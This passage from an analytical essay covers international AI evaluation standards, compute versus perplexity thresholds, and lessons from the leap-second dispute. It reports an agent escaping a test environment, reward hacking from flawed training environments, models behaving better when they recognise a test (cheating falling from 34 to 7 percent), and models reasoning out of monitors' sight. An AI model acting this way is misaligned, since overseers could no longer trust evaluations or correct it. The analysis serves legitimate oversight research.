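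The guidance covers test conditions and scoring, but it largely leaves the choice of task to the evaluator and attaches no consequence to a result. The subjects it omits are also the ones that matter most for dangerous abilities. A model shows it can break into a network by acting as an agent, and a multiple-choice test is a poor substitute.

The members wrote the guidance to help independent evaluators, and it is not binding. It could still become influential if governments and companies require evaluators to follow it when they pay for tests, as many buyers do with ISO standards.

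### The American and British institutes

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also helps keep American time. CAISI drafted practices for automated benchmark tests and released them for public comment in early 2026. The network's July guidance builds on this work, so the United States has influenced the guidance despite staying out of the larger joint tests.

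In a statement of 13 February, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and for international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". The two aims need not conflict, because American developers sell worldwide and would save money if foreign governments accepted tests that resembled American ones.

Britain's influence comes more from organising. As coordinator, AISI turned the San Diego discussions into the guidance, and it has published an engineering playbook for evaluators. After Seoul, the members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, which would fill one of the largest gaps.

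### China's standards and its proposed organisation

China already has a test with pass marks and a legal consequence, which the network lacks. Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its security and register it with the authorities. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published requirements for this assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer. The committee later turned the requirements into a national standard.

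These figures show that a government can set numerical standards for a model's behaviour and make companies meet them. But other countries would not accept what these standards measure as safety. The first category of risk on the committee's list is content that violates "core socialist values", and the requirements concern what a chatbot tells the public much more than whether it could help someone build a weapon. The 5 percent limit on refusing proper questions is still useful, because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

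At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards. He warned that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for the organization's headquarters.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used similar language at the same conference a year later. According to UN News' *Guterres* (2026), he said that a technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity". Many governments of poorer countries agree, so China could win their support for an organisation that the United States would probably not join. As the host, China would also gain influence over technical standards, which it does not mention among its reasons.

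### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI models. The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Six governments signed it that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The declaration remained open to others. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 10 November, lists nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies,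 without Sakana AI.

The wording also differs slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch versions add "verification".

The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with shared technical standards and methods. They agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to set up a public repository. They said the network of institutes could help make results comparable. If they do all this, evaluators in different countries will at least be able to see where their results differ.

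The signatories make a general commitment to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers make a weaker promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a developer that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before. Other developers can argue that a test would be inappropriate, and the declaration does not say who would decide whether that is true.

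The promise on incidents is even more tentative. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they only recognise the value of improving existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No company has to report a particular kind of incident to anyone within a set time. Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

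Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes copies that others have downloaded. Several of the signing companies publish open models, and the signatories acknowledged both the research benefits of such models and the danger that users will remove their safeguards.

The declaration has no deadlines, no penalties and no common limit on risk. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is correct, but a text with limits would probably have had fewer signatures, and the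 promised common framework could still lead to limits.

The missing signatures are a more serious weakness. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone). At most, this was true of the people in the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so three of the most important American companies accepted a text that their own government had not.

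### The call for a UN framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called on the UN's member states to create within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other.

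The UN chief suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

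Guterres cannot oblige states to do any of this, but two new UN bodies could help. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which UN India describes as a way to replace hype and fear with shared evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and GDN Online reported that it was not intended to produce a treaty.

A year is very short compared with the time ISO and the European committees take to write a voluntary standard. States could agree on general principles by November 2027, but judging by the network's progress since 2024, they would need longer to develop a test that gives the same result in different countries' laboratories.

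If countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, Guterres said in Geneva, "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A small country could then rely on a test done elsewhere instead of repeating it, but it would have to trust the laboratory that ran it.

### What governments and companies want

Governments have signed different declarations, and their choices are a fairly good guide to what they want. In February 2025, a summit in Paris ended with a general statement supporting open, inclusive and ethical AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China, France and India among the signatories. A week after the Paris Call of November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse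 of sensitive AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

| Declaration | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | Yes, by 10 November | Yes |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The United States has opposed robust regulation of AI. Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back, and that AI would have "countless revolutionary applications", including in national security (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). The San Francisco Declaration fits this position because it protects American technology from rivals without requiring American companies to test that technology. American officials see China as the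 main rival, and a shared test could require each side to show the other what its best models can do.

Britain refused to sign in 2025 for different reasons. It said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quoted the government as saying it would sign only initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The Paris Call deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which may explain why Britain signed it. Britain also wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

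France, Finland and the Netherlands have another interest, because the AI Act already binds companies that sell in the EU. If other countries adopt similar tests, European companies will be at less of a disadvantage and foreign developers will have less reason to keep their models out of Europe. The declaration's call for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" would suit both regulators and companies.

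Countries without advanced models of their own also fear dependence. In November 2025 *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), signed by two directors at the Paris Peace Forum, called for mid-sized economies to build such models together. It warned that they would otherwise have to choose "between dependence and weakness". In Barbados the prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of computing power, which would also help institutes like Kenya's run their own tests.

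Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September 2026 President Trump and a number of executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. A company that already pays for extensive tests has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same, preferably under a standard close to its own practice. Its safety concerns may still be sincere, but this commercial interest is a reason to have others write the test.

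Neither the United States nor China is part of the Paris Call, and only the United States belongs to the network of institutes. Both countries vote in the international standards committee, SC 42, and at the UN, but neither body has produced a common test for advanced models.

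## Numerical limits for AI, 2023 to December 2026

Lawmakers began to regulate advanced models before there was a common test for them. They decided which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, based on how well a model predicts text, and asked developers to agree on limits that none of them would exceed without better safeguards.

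### Why lawmakers chose training compute

By 2023 researchers had found that language models improved fairly predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. Both changes take more operations. For a standard language model, the total is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

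Compute suited lawmakers for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. An inspector can check it roughly from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A high threshold leaves out universities and small companies, which can't afford such large runs. Lawmakers also had to show only that developers ought to check whether models above the threshold were dangerous, not that every such model was.

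| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | The Commerce Department could revise it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The Commission can amend it unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
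| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature must amend the law, and a state department reviews the definitions every year |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | The legislature must amend the law |

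The European threshold is less rigid than the American ones. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. California's officials have no such power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations stays outside SB 53 however capable it is.

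The laws also differ in which compute counts toward the total. The preamble to the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, meaning text written by another model. California's definition mentions the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not synthetic data. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 5 × 10²⁵ to generate the data, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the European definition but 6 × 10²⁵ on a narrow reading of the Californian one.

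### How the threshold has aged

Developers keep learning to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. The result depends heavily on the rate. With a threefold yearly gain, the ability would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, still just above the European threshold.

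On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included models that had advanced the frontier, and many had used far fewer. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*.

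"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. In that case SB 53 would still cover Anthropic's strongest models, though not most of the others. But Kaplan expected the problem to grow. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that he thought a developer might eventually stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for producing data, which a single-run threshold can miss.

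Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. That expectation makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules that would mainly burden others.

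At a sixfold yearly gain, however, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. To keep covering the same ability, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by six every year. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall to 1.3 × 10²², which a single Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform in about a year at 40 percent of its peak speed. The law would then cover universities and hobbyists. If lawmakers kept the threshold high instead, the law would miss a growing number of capable models.

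The same trend affects proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing centres. backslashN worried that if frontier models needed much less compute than people had assumed, someone could soon train a dangerous one on unmonitored machines.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity reflects the result of training, so a developer can't hide an improvement by achieving it with fewer operations. To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each actual token before that token appeared. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (where *n* = *N*), the average loss *L* and the perplexity are:

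*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^*L*

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. The loss is −ln(0.01) ÷ 4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among about 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

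Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this measure on 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards a language model as essentially a compressor of text and thinks that better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. He also published OpenAI's own results for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. (These are values of the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself cannot be less than 1.)

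The loss can also keep falling after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests and those tests stop being useful. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could therefore treat a low loss as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities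 at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened this into a proposal that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

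They gave a commercial reason for applying the same limits to all developers. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause had made it lose ground to competitors. They did not propose an inspector, a penalty or a number for the first limit.

Perplexity is also a poor measure for a limit defined relative to people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. AI therefore overtook people on perplexity years ago, long before it could do most of their work. Developers could still choose a value at which monitoring becomes unreliable, but they would have to find it by studying models, since human scores would not help.

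### Anthropic's objections and the replies

Kaplan called the loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss OpenAI had published for several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 gives the figures:

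| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

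In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov warned that the result might not apply to closed models. Developers under a real cap would also have more reason to spend money on the stages it did not cover, so the slowdown could be smaller. But halving the speed would still give safety researchers considerably more time.

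Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make the loss look worse than it should. Changing how training winds down, adding a second training goal or testing on text in an unfamiliar format could all raise the loss without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a worse score on a general capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a similar example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would score badly on any ordinary text containing one. They still thought perplexity harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number.

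Kaplan's remaining objection concerns safety. If developers could not improve the first stage of training, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports. In an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same later training, the misbehaviour score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

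Four models from one company are thin evidence for a general rule. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. OpenAI also found that models with a lower loss could do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledged this but expected the models used as monitors to improve as well. Whether a cap on perplexity would make AI safer depends on which of these effects is larger, and nobody has measured that.

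The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had asked for other measurements besides perplexity and had acknowledged that its omission of later training was a difficulty. Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a larger system. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

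### What a limit needs before states can adopt it

States would first have to agree on what to count. For compute, they would have to agree on how to treat synthetic data and small models that learn by imitating larger ones. For perplexity, they could not use the usual average per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim raised this problem in relation to Anthropic, because its models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would seem closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, or of bytes in a standard encoding, would remove this distortion.

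They would also need a reference method, which for perplexity starts with a common text. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own code, which other companies cannot use, and Anthropic's losses of 0.313 for the first Claude and 0.237 for Fable 5.2 are not on the same scale. The text would have to be secret so that it was new to every model, and someone would have to replace it from time to time. The method would also have to specify when in training evaluators measure the model. Evaluators could make manipulation harder by training a copy of the model a little further on ordinary text and recording its best result, because a model that only looked weak would probably improve quickly.

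A laboratory independent of the developers would have to hold the text and compare results. The 0.9-second rule for UTC relied on one service to measure the gap for everyone, but AI has no equivalent. Developers guard their unfinished models closely, and the strongest ones may never leave the company. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like that of employees. Governments would have more reason to trust the figures if two laboratories independently measured the same model and got the same answer. Nobody can afford to repeat a large training run to check its compute, so inspectors would have to work from chip records and the developer's logs.

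Measurements also need a stated tolerance. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission accepted estimates of training compute accurate to within 30 percent. This is generous but does little harm, since a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency amounts to 30 percent in less than two months. Small errors matter more for perplexity. The losses of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 differ by only 0.006. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1 and the tokens were independent, a sample of 10,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.02. A new secret text of that length could therefore move a model across a limit by chance. A million tokens would reduce the margin to about 0.002, although real tokens would require a larger sample because they depend on their neighbours.

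Finally, states would need a rule for changing the number. A compute threshold has to fall to keep covering the same abilities, so delay favours developers who want less regulation. If a legislature took three years to revise the threshold, a sixfold yearly efficiency gain would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 216. Under OpenAI's proposal, the limit would stay in place until developers reached a safety milestone, so delay would hold them back. The companies waiting to continue should not have the final say on whether they have reached the milestone.

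The first perplexity limit would have to be set quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the acceleration might be partly an artefact of the measurements, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small. But if the trend is real and continues, OpenAI's loss will fall from 0.732, the figure for its unreleased November model, to between 0.68 and 0.70 in roughly two and a half to four months, or by the end of March 2027.

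## Which lessons of the leap second carry over to AI

Twenty-two years passed between the American proposal to let UT1−UTC reach an hour and the vote that allowed it. If AI developers want a first limit on perplexity before OpenAI's next large improvement, they may have only a few months. Lessons from the leap second that depend on having decades are of little use to them. Six lessons seem worth testing against what has happened in AI so far.

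### Consensus rules favour the existing rule

At the ITU, one objecting government could hold up a draft in the study group, and each stalemate left the 0.9-second limit in force. AI bodies can proceed somewhat more easily when members disagree. No single country can block a draft in SC 42, the international AI committee. The government institutes that test models publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions.

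A stalemate has a different effect in AI, however. Opponents of the leap second proposal kept a rule that worked and had to keep applying it at their own expense. In most countries, no binding test applies to AI, so a company or government that wants no test can get its way by asking for more study.

When a law sets a number, such as a compute threshold, a stalemate over updating that number weakens the law, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The 0.9-second limit never became outdated in this way.

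The lesson about consensus rules carries over to AI, where the consequences are worse. But these rules only partly explain what happened in the leap second dispute, since about two-thirds of the governments at the 2012 assembly were opposed or undecided. Consensus rules can also block a text that should be blocked.

### A body with clear competence can end a deadlock

The CGPM could settle the matter partly because its 2018 definition and the BIPM's 2020 agreement with the ITU had made it clearer who was responsible for UTC. No treaty gives any body a similar responsibility for AI tests.

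Metrology organisations have started to take an interest in AI. In March 2026 they held a workshop on "AI for metrology and metrology for AI", according to CIPM, and a task group drafted a white paper on AI regulations around the world. OIML, which coordinates legal rules for measuring instruments, lists the same project in its *Examples of international activities*. The white paper surveys regulations, which is still far from testing a model. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) argues that measurement institutes can help build public confidence in AI and develop standards for it. Each country has only one national metrology institute, so it would at least be clear whom to ask.

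These organisations would also have to bring in people from outside their own field. The BIPM's director, A. Koo, told the CIPM that the experts who represent partner organisations on one joint committee often come from metrology institutes too, so the metrologists may be, in Koo's words, "talking to ourselves". Such a committee could write a test for AI agents that is precise but measures the wrong thing.

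The lesson about a clear mandate carries over only in part, because the CGPM's authority over UTC also has a practical basis. The BIPM, which computes UTC, works under the CGPM, and the IERS, which decides on leap seconds, has promised to act on its resolutions. Companies make AI models, however, and an international body could only test the models and ask governments to act on the results. A clear mandate would still be worth having because it would end arguments about who decides, but somebody would also have to make the developers comply.

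### States can agree on a principle before a number

CGPM (2022) agreed to raise the maximum value of UT1−UTC without setting the new maximum, but the member states knew who would propose it, roughly when, and what it had to achieve.

The CIPM has since tried a similar approach with a reference time for the Moon, and its experience shows that agreeing on a principle can leave the technical choice just as hard. Clocks on the Moon run at a slightly different rate from clocks on Earth, and specialists could not agree whether to define lunar time at the Moon's surface or at its centre. In January 2026 the CIPM published a draft resolution that did not choose between them, and a workshop in Vienna the next month did not reach a consensus either.

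The Paris Call of November 2026 contains a principle, a common framework for evaluating advanced models, but no date and no body assigned to propose a limit. OpenAI's leaders likewise proposed limits on capability without giving a figure. A more serious difficulty is that states that agree to control dangerous models have not yet agreed on which quantity to limit. This is a much larger question to postpone than the choice between a minute and an hour was in 2022, when every government knew what the number would measure.

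The same order could still work for AI if states agreed on which quantity to limit before they argued about its maximum. They would also need a deadline, because without one the Paris signatories can keep agreeing indefinitely without reaching a decision.

### Long transitions win over owners of legacy systems

The evidence for this lesson is weak even for time. In 2022 the CGPM allowed a transition of up to thirteen years, but Russia still voted against the resolution. Four years later the states allowed just over seven months, and there was little visible resistance. The slow growth of the gap probably reassured owners of old equipment more than the length of the transition did, since very little will break on 20 May 2027. Radio stations, which have until 2040 to replace their code, are a better example of the lesson.

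The EU made a similar concession for AI when it exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. That may be reasonable for an expensive medical device that a hospital expects to use for ten years. It makes much less sense for the most capable models, which developers replace within months. A two-year transition could exempt nearly every model the rule was written for, and those models would probably be obsolete by the time the rule applied to their successors.

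Open models are the exception, because people keep copies for years and no developer can update or withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded. This is a full legacy problem, but a longer transition does not solve it, because the owners of the copies may be unknown or unwilling to comply. The lesson does not carry over to advanced models.

### Private workarounds fill the gap and then diverge

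While the ITU studied leap seconds, companies invented smears that did not match each other. AI developers have likewise written their own safety frameworks and tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a loss, but they measure it on different private texts.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the history of the internet. TCP/IP, the protocols that computers use to exchange data, spread through fast and open development, while OSI, a more formal alternative, fell behind. The paper warns that corporate standards will dominate AI if standards bodies cannot shorten their procedures, and that nobody can add a common system once those standards are entrenched.

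The leap smears support the warning about speed but not the one about retrofitting. They were well established by 2022, yet the CGPM is making them unnecessary by abolishing the leap second. Company tests for AI would be harder to replace, because AI will still need testing.

Some proposals would start with the companies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests that developers could first agree on a list of abilities that give early warning of danger, through an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum. National and international bodies could then bring in other interested parties and turn the list into a formal standard. The reason for starting with companies is that formal standards take a long time to develop. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), which is about listing the components of AI software, gives typical times of 24 to 36 months at ISO and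 IEC and 18 to 48 months at IEEE, a large engineering association. It also describes a community route, in which open working groups develop a specification before it enters the formal process.

The history of leap second smears is not very encouraging for this plan, since Bloomberg and Meta had technical reasons for keeping their own methods. AI companies also have commercial reasons to differ, because a test that one company's models pass easily may be expensive for its competitors.

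Divergence is also harder to repair in AI. Anyone who knows which smear a clock used can convert its time stamps back to UTC with a published formula, but no formula converts a model's loss on OpenAI's code into its loss on Anthropic's text. This lesson carries over more completely than the other five.

### A quantified risk can bring a date forward

The BIPM's rough estimate of the chance of a negative leap second helped move the date forward by eight years. Specialists had compared rival models in the same workshops, and the CCTF then asked users how much risk they would accept.

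Nobody has a comparably authoritative estimate for a serious AI accident. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists risk assessment designed for AI as an open area of research. It notes that the insurance industry's methods suit harms that can be priced but can miss those that arise when several risks interact. It also gives developers a reason to want better measurement, because more certainty about a model would reduce the need for large safety margins.

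The leap second dispute suggests that such an estimate can be useful without being precise. Regulators could ask banks, hospitals and electricity companies what probability of a major AI-assisted attack in the next five years they would tolerate, then ask specialists whether the actual risk is clearly higher. The CCTF got a usable answer in much the same way.

Two conditions helped the CCTF, however. Ending leap seconds early cost most users very little, and the people estimating the risk had no product to sell. Slowing down AI could cost developers billions of dollars, and they hold much of the information needed for an estimate. No one has yet changed the date of an AI rule because of an estimated probability, so this lesson is plausible but unproven.

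### Measuring a planet and measuring a model

All six lessons come from a dispute in which nobody questioned the measurements. Radio telescopes on different continents observe the same distant objects, and the IERS uses the results to calculate UT1 to within a few tens of microseconds, more than ten thousand times finer than the 0.9-second limit. Britain and the United States disagreed about how large UT1−UTC should be allowed to become.

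AI evaluation is at a much earlier stage than timekeeping. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". *The Singapore Consensus* likewise finds that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

Repeating a test more carefully would solve only some of this. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates several questions about validity, including whether a test measures the intended property (such as deception instead of skill at a particular game), whether it resembles real use, and what conclusions the score supports. These questions hardly arise for UT1, because it measures the angle through which the Earth has turned, which is what astronomers want to know.

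The Earth also turns the same way whether or not anyone is observing it, whereas AI models can often recognise a test and could behave differently during one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers of closed models did better than its predecessors.

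Even this measurement depended on the method. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, because questions that worked well on one model worked badly on another. In a separate comparison, 11.25 percent of the variation in the ratings came from which model had written the transcript, though this should have made no difference. They measured only whether models could recognize a test when asked, and a model that can do so may not do it unprompted during ordinary work.

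There is evidence that recent models think about whether they are being tested. Anthropic's audit of its model Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

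A small experiment gives some idea of how large this effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and used one environment.

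Simple arithmetic shows why an effect like this would matter for a standard. Suppose a model cheats in 7 percent of tasks when it believes it is being tested and in 34 percent otherwise. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is:

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 34% = 20.5%

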